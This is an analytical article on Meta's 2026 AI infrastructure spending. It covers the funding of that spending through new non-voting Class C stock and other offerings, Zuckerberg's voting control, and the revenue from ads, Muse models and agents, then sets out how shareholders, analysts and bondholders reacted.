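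Pay for new hires has also offset much of the savings from layoffs. Second-quarter share-based pay rose by $2.8 billion, nearly as much as the layoffs would save in a whole year, assuming $400,000 per job. I am therefore wary of claims that layoffs pay for the data centers.

Cutting spending on Reality Labs would save a similar amount. Meta said with its third-quarter results that it would move investment away from the division. 杨 reports that Meta expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, which would free $3 billion to $4 billion a year. The cutback hasn't shown up in the division's losses yet. Reality Labs lost $12.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the forecast implies a fourth-quarter loss of $5.2 billion to $6.2 billion, more than in any earlier quarter of the year.

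### What is the new class of stock for?

On the July follow-up call, an analyst asked Susan Li whether Meta might issue new stock to fund its investments. She replied that Meta had no plans to announce. She also said that operating cash flow was the "primary pillar" of Meta's funding and that the company would evaluate all of its options for 2027.

Her answer was accurate but left out a great deal. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in May, management had shown the board forecasts that Meta would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that fall. A special committee of directors was already negotiating with Mark Zuckerberg over a new kind of stock. The committee met 33 times in eight months, and Gerut reports that its members once discussed resigning if they couldn't reach a deal.

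The result was Class C common stock, which Meta announced on 21 October.

| Class | Votes per share | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Public investors and employees |
| B | 10 | Mostly Zuckerberg; shares become Class A when he sells them |
| C | None | Every shareholder, from January 2027 |

Meta plans to create its new Class C stock on 19 January 2027 and then give shareholders one Class C share for each Class A or Class B share they own, according to its *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026). The statement lists raising capital and paying employees among the uses for the new stock.

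Handing out the shares raises no cash. Suppose an investor owns 100 Class A shares worth $600 each. After the distribution she has 100 Class A and 100 Class C shares, and if the market values both classes equally, each is worth about $300. She still has $60,000 of stock, and Meta has received nothing. (Earnings per share will also roughly halve, because there will be twice as many shares.)

Meta gets cash only when it sells additional Class C shares, which it expects to do "from time to time." The distribution prepares for those sales by creating a market for the stock. The committee acknowledged that Meta had enough capital for its current needs, but it wanted to act before Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI took more of investors' available money.

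### Has Meta already sold stock?

Soon after its third-quarter results, Meta launched two stock offerings, neither of which used Class C.

One was for 250 million depositary shares, each representing one-twentieth of a share of mandatory convertible preferred stock. Preferred stock pays its dividend before common stock does, and "mandatory convertible" means it must later turn into common stock. Investors get a steadier income for a few years, and Meta never has to repay the cash. The amount raised depends on the price. At $50 per depositary share, it would be $12.5 billion, and at $100, it would be $25 billion.

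The other was for $22.5 billion of Class A stock under forward sale agreements. In a typical forward sale, banks borrow existing shares and sell them to investors right away. The company gets paid later, when it delivers new shares to the banks. The arrangement let Meta fix a price before it needed the money, but it did not receive the $22.5 billion immediately.

### How does Zuckerberg's control shape these choices?

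Zuckerberg owns about 13.4% of Meta but controls 60.6% of the votes, so he can elect every director himself. Entities he controls held 56.1% of the votes and approved Class C in writing, without a shareholder meeting, so he didn't need other shareholders' approval.

According to Rijo, Zuckerberg told the committee that he wouldn't support a large stock sale that reduced his voting power. Meta's remaining options were to borrow more, form more ventures with outside investors, or issue nonvoting stock.

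However, Gerut reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion in equity before Zuckerberg lost his voting majority. The vote counts in Meta's filing imply that this would take about 1.2 billion new Class A shares, at roughly $590 each. The table uses that price to estimate how smaller sales would affect his majority, assuming he sells none of his own shares.

| Stock sold | His votes if it is Class A | His votes if it is Class C | His share of the company either way |
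|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 60.6% | 13.4% |
| $22.5 billion | 60.2% | 60.6% | 13.2% |
| $100 billion | 58.8% | 60.6% | 12.6% |
| $300 billion | 55.6% | 60.6% | 11.2% |
| $700 billion | 50.0% | 60.6% | 9.1% |

The forward sale of Class A stock reduces Zuckerberg's voting power by less than half a percentage point, which may be why he could accept it. The last column matters more to other investors, because their share of future profits shrinks in the same proportion as his. Class C stock preserves his voting power but still dilutes every shareholder's claim on profits.

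Class C shares also make the halt to buybacks easier for Zuckerberg to accept. Gerut notes that buybacks helped raise his voting power from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6%. Without them, paying employees in Class A shares would slowly reduce his voting power again. Meta has changed its employee stock plan so that it can pay them in Class C shares instead.

Zuckerberg also has personal reasons to want the new shares. He has pledged Meta stock to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, his philanthropic organization, and he faced a possible multibillion-dollar tax bill from Proposition 40, a wealth tax on California's November ballot. *Zuckerberg strikes deal with Meta's board to stay in California* (Barrett, 2026) connects the new stock to that tax.

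Under the deal, he can sell a fifth of his Class C shares right away, worth about $20 billion at the prices above. He can sell the rest only if he sells or converts an equal number of voting shares. Raising $20 billion by selling Class B shares would have cut his voting power by about three percentage points.

Some shareholders have sued to block Zuckerberg's non-voting share plan, arguing that he "has always been fixated with his control" (Dina, 2026). They have little chance of stopping it by voting, since Meta's shareholders rejected a slate of proposals from outside investors at the annual meeting in May 2026 (Barchart, 2026).

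An investor lawsuit led the company to drop an earlier plan for non-voting stock in 2017, shortly before the trial. Shareholders had approved the plan in 2016, and it would have let Zuckerberg give away most of his shares and keep control (Fortune, 2016). Meta has a better business case this time, because it expects to need the money. But the $700 billion figure weakens the argument that the new stock had to be non-voting, since Meta could have raised hundreds of billions by selling Class A shares while keeping Zuckerberg's majority intact.

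## What does Meta expect from the spending, and what has it earned so far?

Meta expects to make money from its new capacity through better advertising, AI agents, paid access to its models and possibly renting computing power to other companies. So far, nearly all the income has come from ads. The newer AI products have attracted millions of users, but there is no sign in Meta's accounts that they have earned much yet.

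### Why does Meta want so much capacity now?

On Meta's July earnings call, Susan Li argued that the industry had built too little capacity for AI and that it would stay scarce for the foreseeable future. She said Meta could still use more computing power profitably in its existing apps, even without new products. On this view, a server that starts running in 2026 is worth more than the same server starting in 2029, so Meta plans to get as much capacity as it can in 2026 and 2027 and is holding off on buying chips for later years. Li cited Reels, the short videos on Instagram and Facebook, as a precedent, saying earlier additions of capacity there had proved extremely valuable.

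Meta also wants to own the models that run on this capacity. Wells Fargo analyst Ken Gawrelski asked why Meta couldn't rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mark Zuckerberg answered that they weren't as good as the best closed models and other companies might stop releasing them. He also thinks Meta can build better products if it designs the whole system, from the data center to the model, as it did with its social networks.

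Li made the more modest claim that she expects AI products to be valuable to Meta's 3.6 billion users and millions of businesses whether or not its models are among the best, though a leading model would open up more markets. If she is right, much of the new capacity would be useful even if Meta's models fell behind. But the cost of training a leading model would also be harder to justify, and Zuckerberg said this training takes up a substantial amount of Meta's computing power.

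### What if AI develops slowly?

On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg argued for building early. If very capable AI arrives soon, Meta will be ready. If it takes longer, the ad and recommendation systems can use the extra computing power. In the worst case, Meta can pause building and grow into the capacity it already has.

Meta did something similar after 2022, when it cancelled data center projects and let revenue catch up. The argument works well for buildings but less well for chips, which lose value even when unused.

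If Meta spends $140 billion in 2026, the midpoint of its October forecast, and the split matches the earlier estimates, 60% would go on servers that last 5.5 years and the rest on assets that last 25 years. The table shows how much value these assets would lose if they all then stood idle for two years.

| | Cost | Value lost in two years | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $84 billion | $30.5 billion | 36% |
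| Buildings and other assets | $56 billion | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Total | $140 billion | $35.0 billion | 25% |

Leaving everything idle is an extreme case. If a quarter of the capacity stood idle, the loss would be about $8.8 billion, which Meta could absorb. But the table assumes servers lose value evenly, and they may lose it faster at first as newer chips arrive. A pause also wouldn't release Meta from the $121.4 billion of commitments due in 2027.

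Using the chips for ads and recommendations is better than leaving them idle, though how much better depends on how soon extra computing power stops improving those systems. Outsiders can't check Zuckerberg's October statement that Meta hadn't found that limit yet, which appears in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), a Chinese translation of the earnings call.

Meta takes the problem into account in its plan for 2028 onward, which delays the purchases that would lose value fastest, but not in its plan for 2026 and 2027.

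### Has AI raised advertising revenue?

Ad revenue grew 27%, or nearly $13 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. On the July call, Zuckerberg pointed to Meta's ad growth as evidence that its AI investments were paying off. In the third quarter, ad revenue grew 26% to $63.1 billion, as the number of ads rose 10% and the average price per ad rose 14%.

AI is probably part of the reason. Meta uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to work out what posts are about and whom they might interest. Time spent on Instagram rose by more than 10% in the year to the second quarter, which Li attributed largely to better recommendations. More time in the app gives Meta more chances to show ads.

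But Li also listed causes unrelated to Meta's AI. Ad prices rose in the second quarter partly because economic conditions were better than a year earlier and exchange rates had moved in Meta's favor. The number of ads rose partly because Meta had more users and changed how many ads it showed them.

Meta's revenue grew 22% in both 2024 and 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it grew 29%, from $141.1 billion to $181.7 billion, according to the company's quarterly results (Meta, 2026). As a rough comparison, Meta would have taken in $9.6 billion less if growth had stayed at 22%.

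That $9.6 billion doesn't measure what AI earned. Meta was already using AI to choose ads in 2024 and 2025. The figure is too low if growth would have slowed without further investment, and too high if the economy and exchange rates account for much of the faster growth.

Li said that Advantage+, Meta's set of AI tools for running ad campaigns, had reached $75 billion in annual revenue, almost a third of Meta's ad revenue at the second quarter's pace. Not all of that is additional revenue, because the figure includes money that advertisers would otherwise have spent on campaigns they set up by hand.

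### What do Meta's ad tests measure?

Li gave more direct evidence in July, when she said new models had generated 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a sign-up. The new models learn from how people respond to ads and ordinary posts, and work alongside GEM, a large model that ranks ads.

Companies usually measure this kind of improvement with a randomized test. One group of people sees ads chosen by the old system, and another group sees ads chosen by the new one. Li didn't describe Meta's tests, but hypothetical results that match her percentages would look like this:

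| | People | Clicks | Conversions | Conversions per 100 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| New system | 1,000,000 | 10,830 | 1,157 | 10.7 |

Because people are assigned to groups at random, a stronger economy or a holiday can't explain the difference. A well-run test like this is good evidence that the new system chooses ads better. Conversions also rose more than clicks, which suggests the people who clicked were more interested in what they saw.

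Meta's revenue didn't necessarily rise by 8.3% or 15.7%, because Meta earns more only if the better results persuade advertisers to spend more. Suppose an advertiser spends $10,000 a month and gets 1,000 sales, at an advertising cost of $10 each. With 15.7% more conversions, it gets 1,157 sales at $8.64 each, but Meta still receives $10,000. Many advertisers will probably spend more, though it may take months, and the test doesn't measure whether they do.

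The test can also exaggerate the benefit. If both groups draw on the same advertising budgets and the new system spends them faster, less money is left for the old system, so the gap between the groups is wider than the gain Meta would get from switching everyone over. A better model may also find more people who were about to buy anyway, which produces more conversions but few additional sales.

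Even a perfect revenue test comparing the new model with the old one wouldn't show how Meta would have done with a smaller budget. Some of the improvement comes from better engineering and data, and Meta might have got part of it without buying more servers. To measure what the servers contributed, Meta would have to run the same design with different amounts of computing power. Much of the equipment it paid for in the second quarter probably wasn't running yet and so didn't contribute to the improvements Li reported in July.

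Most individual gains are much smaller than 15.7%. Li said that early trials using large language models to understand people's preferences had raised conversions in advertisers' apps by 1% on Instagram. Meta's largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels increased Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Still, a 1% increase in ad revenue would bring in about $2.5 billion a year.

### How good are the Muse models?

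Meta Superintelligence Labs has released models quickly since April 2026.

| Date | Main releases |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark, the division's first model |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, and Muse Image for making pictures |
| Between July and October 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3, Muse Code for programming, and two open-weight models |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder |

The early models were cheap to run but not among the most capable. On the July call, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler put Muse Spark 1.1 close to the "Pareto frontier," but at its cheaper, less capable end. (A model is on that frontier if no other model is both better and cheaper.) Zuckerberg replied that the lab was building up from smaller models to larger ones.

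Muse Wonder is much stronger. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure* that the most capable version, Muse Wonder Full, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks, including DeepSWE, a collection of coding challenges. Meta had a model that could compete with those of the leading labs about 15 months after it formed the division.

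That success makes the larger markets Li described more plausible, especially selling AI to programmers. It matters less for advertising, where Meta was growing quickly before it had a leading model. Its benchmark lead may not last long, because rivals keep releasing new models. Meta is working on a larger successor to Muse Wonder and a smaller model intended to match it at lower cost.

By July, the number of people using Meta AI each day had risen 60% since Meta rebuilt the assistant around Muse Spark. By October, the average time each person spent using it had doubled since April. Meta didn't give the number of users behind either figure, and greater use of a free assistant raises costs before it raises revenue.

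### Will businesses pay for AI agents?

Meta's business agents answer customers' questions and complete sales on WhatsApp and Messenger, and Meta has begun adding them to Instagram. By July, more than a million businesses were using them every week. Meta was due to start charging for them in August, so the July figure is weak evidence of how many will pay.

Zuckerberg plans to charge by subscription and by volume. Over time, he wants more businesses to pay only when an agent gets them a result, as they do with many ads. Charging for results suits Meta, which already sells to millions of advertisers and has an auction system that sets prices.

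Li's best example was Movida, a Brazilian car rental company that uses an agent to take bookings on WhatsApp. Over one month, its daily bookings through WhatsApp were 44% higher than in the same period a year earlier, and the agent handled 85% of conversations without human help. The 85% figure suggests that the agent saves staff time. The rise in bookings is weaker evidence of a benefit, because some of those customers might otherwise have booked by phone or on Movida's website, and the company may have grown anyway.

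If a million businesses each paid $50 a month, Meta would earn $600 million a year, or about 0.2% of its expected 2026 revenue. To earn $10 billion a year at that price, it would need almost 17 million paying businesses. Meta has enough business users to reach that number, but the product would have to be far larger than it was in July.

### How much could the personal agent earn?

In July, Zuckerberg was still promising a personal agent that would work for people around the clock. Meta launched it in August as Muse, the same name it uses for its models. Veiga (2026) reports in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October.

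Zuckerberg said in October that about a quarter of those people used Muse on any given day. That is roughly 2.5 million people, a fast start for a new product but fewer than one in a thousand of Meta's daily users. He also said people were more than twice as likely to keep using Muse as they had been to keep using Threads, Meta's text-based social network, soon after Threads launched.

Shopping is the most common use of Muse. More than a quarter of its users have used it for something related to shopping, and the average order is over $200. Most people can use Muse for free, and Meta plans to take a commission from merchants on the sales it brings them. Heavy users and businesses will be able to pay for a subscription.

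If 2.5 million people each placed one $200 order a month and Meta took 5%, it would earn $300 million a year, less than it takes in from ads in half a day. Both the number of orders and the commission rate are guesses.

*Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps in the long run. In the United States, those apps earn hundreds of dollars per user each year. To earn $300 a year from one person at a 5% commission, Meta would need them to buy $6,000 of goods through Muse, or 30 orders of $200. A $25 monthly subscription would bring in the same amount. Some people will spend that much, but it is a lot to expect of the average user of a free product.

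Muse is also expensive to run, and Meta hasn't released it worldwide yet. Zuckerberg expects Meta to use computing power more than ten times as efficiently within a year, and thinks Muse could become very profitable within several years. But he also wants it to reach billions of people. Going from 10 million users to one billion would multiply the computing work by 100 if each person used Muse as much as now. Even after a tenfold gain in efficiency, Meta would need ten times as much computing power for Muse as it uses today.

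### Is Meta earning money from its models and subscriptions?

Meta's apps earned $1.0 billion from sources other than advertising in the second quarter of 2026, up 73% from a year earlier, and $1.1 billion in the third quarter, up 59%. This revenue includes subscriptions and is where early sales of AI services are most likely to appear.

On Meta's July follow-up call, however, Li attributed most of the growth to paid messaging on WhatsApp and to subscriptions. Marketing messages, which businesses pay to send to customers, contributed the most to the growth in messaging. Meta uses AI to predict who is likely to read a message, but it could sell these messages without building a leading AI model.

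In July, Meta had recently begun selling access to Muse Spark through an API, which lets developers use the model in their own software. It had also just launched Meta One, a subscription with extra tools and AI features. Neither had been on sale long enough to add much to second-quarter revenue. By the third quarter, non-ad revenue from the apps had grown by only about $100 million, so the AI products can't have added much more than that unless messaging revenue fell.

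The case for selling access to models is that once Meta has paid the large fixed cost of training Muse Wonder for its own apps, each additional customer adds only the cost of running it. In October, Zuckerberg described the API, Muse Code and other business services as high-margin, and Meta has set up an enterprise platform to sell them. He acknowledged in July that selling to companies this way was "a somewhat different muscle" from Meta's ad business. 东方财富网 expects AI products to begin adding revenue in 2027 at the earliest and large-scale sales to take longer.

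### Has Meta sold any computing power?

Bloomberg reported on 1 July 2026 that Meta was building a cloud business to sell its excess computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*). Later that month, *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (The News International, 2026) described early talks for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to lease computing power from Meta. Under the proposed deal, Anthropic would pay Meta more than $10 billion over two years, in monthly installments.

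The deal would bring in at least $417 million a month, a third of the $1.25 billion a month that Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute*, gives for Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX. At $5 billion a year, it would exceed all non-advertising revenue from Meta's apps. Neither company appears to have announced a deal since.

In July, Zuckerberg described the offers for Meta's computing power as a "significant premium" to what Meta had paid, while Li, on the follow-up call, spoke of "multiples" of it. Neither gave a number, and a 30% premium would justify very different decisions from a price three times the cost. Li also said Meta would put its own needs first and had no timetable for sales.

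Zuckerberg prefers to sell "intelligence," meaning the output of Meta's models, because he expects much higher profit margins from it than from renting out servers. Suppose a server costs Meta $1 an hour. Meta could rent it out for $1.50 an hour, or use it to run a Muse model and sell the output for $3. Selling the output brings in twice as much revenue, but only if customers buy enough to keep the server fully busy. If they use it less than half the time, Meta would earn more by renting it out, because a tenant pays whether or not the server is busy.

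So Zuckerberg's preference makes sense only if Meta can find enough customers for its models. The release of Muse Wonder improved its chances. Renting to Anthropic would be a more certain source of income, but it would also help a competitor that sells to the same programmers and businesses.

Meta is also renting capacity from other companies. When Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan asked about this, Zuckerberg said there was nowhere near enough computing power to meet demand. That shortage explains why Meta gets offers for its own capacity, but a company that is short of capacity has less reason to accept them.

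### How much would the 2026 spending have to earn?

It is possible to estimate how much extra profit Meta needs from one year of capital spending. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- Meta spends $140 billion in 2026, with 60% going on servers that last 5.5 years and 40% on assets that last 25 years.
- Nothing has any resale value at the end of its life.
- Investors want a return of 10% a year before tax.
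- The extra profit starts in the first year and stays level for as long as each asset lasts.

The calculation is the same as for repaying a loan in equal yearly installments, where *r* is the return and *n* is the number of years:

Yearly profit needed = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

- Servers: $84 billion × 0.245 = $20.6 billion
- Buildings and other assets: $56 billion × 0.110 = $6.2 billion

Meta would therefore need about $26.8 billion of extra profit a year, before depreciation, until the servers wore out. Subtracting depreciation would count the cost of the assets twice, because the installments already cover it. The table shows how the required profit changes with the return and the life of the servers.

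| Return before tax | Servers last 5.5 years | Servers last 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $21.8 billion | $27.7 billion |
| 10% | $26.8 billion | $32.7 billion |
| 15% | $32.2 billion | $38.1 billion |

New revenue also brings new running costs, such as electricity and staff. If Meta keeps 60 cents of each new dollar after paying them, it needs about $45 billion of extra revenue a year to earn the 10% return. It needs about $33 billion if it keeps 80 cents, and $67 billion if it keeps 40 cents.

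Meta's revenue is growing by more than $45 billion a year. Gerut reports a fourth-quarter revenue forecast of $73 billion to $76 billion, which would make 2026 revenue about $54 billion to $57 billion higher than in 2025. If the capital spending produced all of that growth, the investment would easily pay for itself.

But much of the revenue growth would probably have happened anyway. Revenue grew 22% in each of the previous two years, and the same rate in 2026 would add $44 billion. The 2026 forecast is only $9.5 billion to $12.5 billion above that, which is between a fifth and just over a quarter of the $45 billion.

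This comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because much of the equipment it bought in 2026 had little or no time to generate revenue that year. It is fairer to compare 2026 revenue with the $72.2 billion Meta spent in 2025. On the same assumptions, that spending needs to bring in about $23 billion of extra revenue a year, and the faster growth in 2026 covers roughly half that amount. The true share could be higher, since AI may also have helped Meta keep growing at 22%.

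Profit is a harder test, because Meta's other AI costs have risen too. Meta's first- and second-quarter results show that operating income before depreciation, excluding the legal and severance charges, was about $11 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. That is roughly $23 billion a year from all sources of growth combined, compared with the $26.8 billion that the 2026 spending alone would need to earn. About two-thirds of the increase came in the first quarter, before expenses jumped.

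The newer products are still too small to make much difference. At the third quarter's pace, all of the apps' non-advertising revenue would be $4.4 billion a year. For now, the return depends on advertising, and each further year of spending at this level would require another $26.8 billion in annual profit.

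## How did investors and analysts judge the results?

Meta's shares fell 7.95% on 30 July 2026, the day after it published its second-quarter results, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks advance as tech shares rebound* (2026). The company lost almost $120 billion in market value, about 15 times the $7.8 billion fall in its quarterly free cash flow. Because share prices reflect many years of expected profits, a loss that large suggests investors now expected lower profits well beyond 2026.

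### How far did the shares fall?

Reports of the first fall in Meta's share price range from 4% to 10%, depending on when the reporter checked. Shares trade for a few hours after the market closes, with fewer buyers and sellers than usual, so prices can swing while executives are still answering questions. *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%* (2026), from the Associated Press, gives a fall of $24.76, or 4.2%. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s AI bill swallows nearly all of its free cash flow* (2026) reported a fall of more than 8%. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed*, reported a fall of as much as 10% that later narrowed to 7%.

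The 30 July and late October prices below are calculated from the reported percentage falls.

| Date | Share price | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July, at the close | $585.61 | Just before the results |
| 29 July, after hours | About $527 to $561 | Down 4.2% to 10% |
| 30 July, at the close | About $539 | Down 7.95% on the day |
| 24 September | $777.59 | Highest price in a year |
| Late October | About $630 | Close to 19% below the September high |

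### Did one-off charges cause the profit miss?

Meta earned $6.18 a share in the second quarter, below the $7.22 analysts had expected on average, according to Calcalist's *Meta’s AI gamble hits cash flow*. Revenue was $60.80 billion, slightly above the forecast of $60.24 billion.

The legal and severance charges were large enough to explain the whole $1.04 shortfall. They totaled $3.58 billion, or $1.40 a share before tax. If Meta could deduct all of that at the 21% federal rate, the cost after tax was $1.10 a share.

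But analysts knew about the May layoffs and may already have included severance in their forecasts. The legal charges alone reduced earnings by $0.74 to $0.94 a share, or 71% to 90% of the shortfall, depending on how much of the charges Meta could deduct for tax.

The result is similar for operating income. *Meta postQ* (Sharma and Kyal, 2026) compared Meta's results with forecasts compiled by Visible Alpha, a data service owned by S&P Global. Expenses were 8.4% higher than analysts expected, and operating income was 12.6% lower. These figures imply that analysts expected operating income of about $21.5 billion. Without the two charges, Meta would have reported $22.4 billion.

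### So why did the shares fall so much?

The low free cash flow shouldn't have been much of a surprise. Shortly before Meta's results, Calcalist reported that analysts expected its free cash flow to fall 95.7% in 2026, to $1.85 billion. Meta had already generated $12.4 billion in the first quarter, so the analysts must have expected it to burn more than $10 billion over the rest of the year.

Analysts changed their 2026 forecasts only slightly after the results. Sharma and Kyal found that estimates of full-year revenue rose 0.3%, capital spending 1.9% and total expenses 2.5%. If the new expense estimates were near the middle of Meta's own forecast, the 2.5% increase was about $4 billion. Second-quarter expenses had exceeded expectations by $3.3 billion, so most of that increase came from costs Meta had already reported.

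Roytburg reported that Susan Li declined to say what 2027 would cost. Shareholders had learned that expenses could grow twice as fast as revenue, but they did not know how long that would continue.

The reaction to April's results also suggests that investors care more about future spending than about one quarter's free cash flow. Meta reported that first-quarter free cash flow had risen 20% from a year earlier, but its shares fell at least 9% the next day, more than they did after July's results. Meta had just raised the midpoint of its 2026 capital spending forecast by $10 billion.

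### What do the critics say?

JPMorgan's Doug Anmuth downgraded Meta's stock after the April results because he saw a harder path to returns on AI spending outside advertising. Asked on that quarter's earnings call how the new products would grow, Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta had no "very precise plan" for each one, the Financial Times' *Big Tech's $725bn AI spending spree* reported.

By July, outside customers still brought in little income. Semafor's *Meta plunges on AI spending scrutiny* (2026) added that Meta's models "continue to underwhelm." Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester told Calcalist that the AI spending was harder to celebrate "now that the costs are showing up in the numbers."

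Roytburg argued more broadly that America's best businesses are turning into utilities. An electricity company has to keep spending much of the cash it earns on expensive equipment. Meta once needed few physical assets, but now it has to do the same with land, power and chips. She also pointed out that operating profit at the Family of Apps fell to $23.4 billion from $25.0 billion a year earlier, although its revenue grew.

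The 6% fall in the segment's profit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta probably recorded most of its $2.4 billion in legal charges there. The big cases concern Facebook and Instagram. Adding back the full amount would turn the fall into a 3% rise, which is still poor given that revenue grew 28%.

In one way, the comparison with utilities makes Meta look safer than it is. A regulated utility usually has captive customers and a regulator that lets it recover its costs, and its power lines last for decades. Meta has neither protection, and most of its servers will wear out or become obsolete much sooner.

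In the Financial Times in May, Christian Leuz, an accounting professor at the University of Chicago, compared the AI build-out to telecoms and chemicals, industries in which companies periodically build too much capacity and then suffer low margins and weak returns. He called it "essentially a prisoner's dilemma," a situation in which each company does what is best for itself and they all end up worse off.

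For example, suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year if neither builds. If only one builds, it earns $12 billion and its rival earns $4 billion. If both build, each earns $7 billion. Each company earns more by building, whatever the other does, so both build and each earns $3 billion less than if neither had.

If Leuz is right, Meta's spending could be sensible for Meta and still be bad news for its shareholders. If it stopped spending while its rivals continued, it would have $4 billion in this example instead of $7 billion. His argument is strongest for selling AI models and computing power, where companies compete for the same customers. It is weaker for Meta's existing ad business, because better recommendations can also increase the total time people spend in its apps.

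### Is this the metaverse again?

Many investors remember Meta's last big bet, on virtual worlds visited through headsets. Reality Labs, the division behind that bet, has accumulated more than $80 billion in operating losses, according to Calcalist, and still brings in very little revenue.

Before the July results, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, published *A Script for Mark Zuckerberg*, an invented speech for the earnings call. In it, the fictional Zuckerberg admits that the losses "burned a lot of credibility with investors." Executives who have that credibility can ask shareholders to wait several years for a return, but investors want to see revenue sooner from executives who lack it.

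But Thompson also uses 2022 as an argument for spending on AI. Investors disliked Meta's capital spending that year, much of which went on the kind of chips used for AI. ChatGPT came out soon afterwards and made the purchases look farsighted. The chips also helped Meta improve its recommendations and ads.

Meta made two unpopular bets at about the same time, and one of them worked. Today's spending on improving ads looks much more like the successful bet, because it improves an existing business. The personal agent and the sale of AI models are closer to Reality Labs, though they reached customers much faster. The amounts are also larger this time, as Meta expects to spend more on long-lived assets in 2026 alone than Reality Labs has lost in its history.

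### What do Meta's supporters say?

Morningstar, an investment research firm, called the July fall in Meta's share price an overreaction and kept its fair value estimate at $850 a share, 58% above the 30 July close. It argued that Meta could use its computing capacity to improve its own ads or sell it to other AI companies.

There was already good evidence that AI was helping Meta's ad business. The number of ads Meta showed grew 14% in the second quarter, compared with 11% a year earlier, and the price per ad rose 12%, compared with 9%. A company usually has to accept lower prices to sell more, so faster growth in both is a good sign, even if AI was only one of the causes. Luke Stillman of the research firm Madison and Wall told Calcalist that the underlying ad business was performing well and was his firm's main focus.

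The second use, renting out capacity, was still a plan, which Morningstar expected Meta to pursue in 2027. Thompson thinks it would also impose some discipline. With short rental contracts, Meta could compare its own projects with the market rent, and it should take capacity back only when it can earn more by using it. This could reassure investors who doubt Zuckerberg's judgment. But, like the option to leave its leased data centers, renting out capacity would help Meta least in an industry-wide slump.

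Morningstar also expects operating margins in the mid-to-high 30s over the next five years, helped by further cost cuts. Meta's third-quarter margin was near the bottom of that range even excluding its legal settlement, so the forecast depends on costs growing much more slowly than they did in 2026.

Justin Post, who covers internet companies at Bank of America, told the Financial Times in May that free cash flow was low because the big technology companies were "choosing to invest in infrastructure over near-term capital returns to shareholders." They had started with little debt compared with their profits, so he thought they could safely borrow to get through a short period of negative free cash flow.

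That was clearly true of Meta in July, since it could have produced plenty of free cash by spending less. But Post's argument depends on the period being short, and it gets weaker as Meta signs contracts it can't cancel.

### What worried bond investors?

Meta's bondholders get the same interest however well AI products such as Muse do, but they could lose money if Meta borrows too much. They can therefore dislike spending that shareholders support.

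Axios reported in July that bond investors were starting to show signs of concern about the size of the technology companies' bets, but it gave no prices or yields for Meta's bonds. The Financial Times described a worry that off-balance-sheet ventures can obscure who will bear the losses if demand for data centers is lower than expected. An indicator of Meta's credit risk reached a record high in October, according to 张's article on the company's spending commitments.

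The best measure of this concern would be the yield spread, which is the extra interest investors demand to lend to Meta instead of the US government. The yield on Meta's bonds can rise just because government yields rise, even if the spread stays the same. On 29 July, the 30-year government yield jumped from 5.09% to 5.20% because investors were worried about inflation, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft's best day since 2008 leads US stocks* (2026). A rise like this lowers the price of long-term company bonds even if investors' opinion of the companies hasn't changed.

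Meta's longest bonds are especially sensitive to changes in the return investors demand, because they pay a fixed 5.75% until 2065. If investors demanded 6.75%, whether because of inflation or because they trusted Meta less, a bond that cost $100 would be worth about $86.

This would affect Meta mainly when it borrowed again. An extra half percentage point on $25 billion of new bonds would cost $125 million a year, less than 0.5% of what Meta spent on long-lived assets in the second quarter alone. Bond investors would have to become much more worried before higher interest costs forced Meta to slow its spending.

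### Why did Microsoft's shares rise?

Meta and Microsoft reported on the same evening, and both had lower free cash flow than a year earlier. The next day Microsoft's shares rose 15.5%, their largest one-day gain since 2008.

| Company | Free cash flow | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Shares after second-quarter results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $0.8 billion in the quarter | $130–145 billion | Down 8% |
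| Microsoft | About $20 billion in the quarter | Plans by fiscal year, from July to June | Up 15.5% |
| Alphabet | Negative in the quarter | Up to $205 billion | Down more than 7% |
| Amazon | Negative for 2026, on analysts' forecasts | About $200 billion | Up more than 9% after hours |

The figures are not fully comparable. The companies treat finance leases differently. Amazon also reports free cash flow for the previous twelve months instead of for each quarter, and its capital spending includes warehouses and robots, as Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* notes.

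Meta spent 98 cents on chips, data centers and other big purchases for every dollar of cash its business generated in the quarter, while Alphabet's Google spent $1.15, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Microsoft could point to revenue from its spending, as its cloud division, Azure, passed $100 billion in annual revenue for the first time. Microsoft can rent the servers it installs to customers, whose payments appear in Azure's revenue, while the benefit of Meta's servers is mostly hidden inside its ad revenue. Meta's servers could be earning a better return than Microsoft's, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

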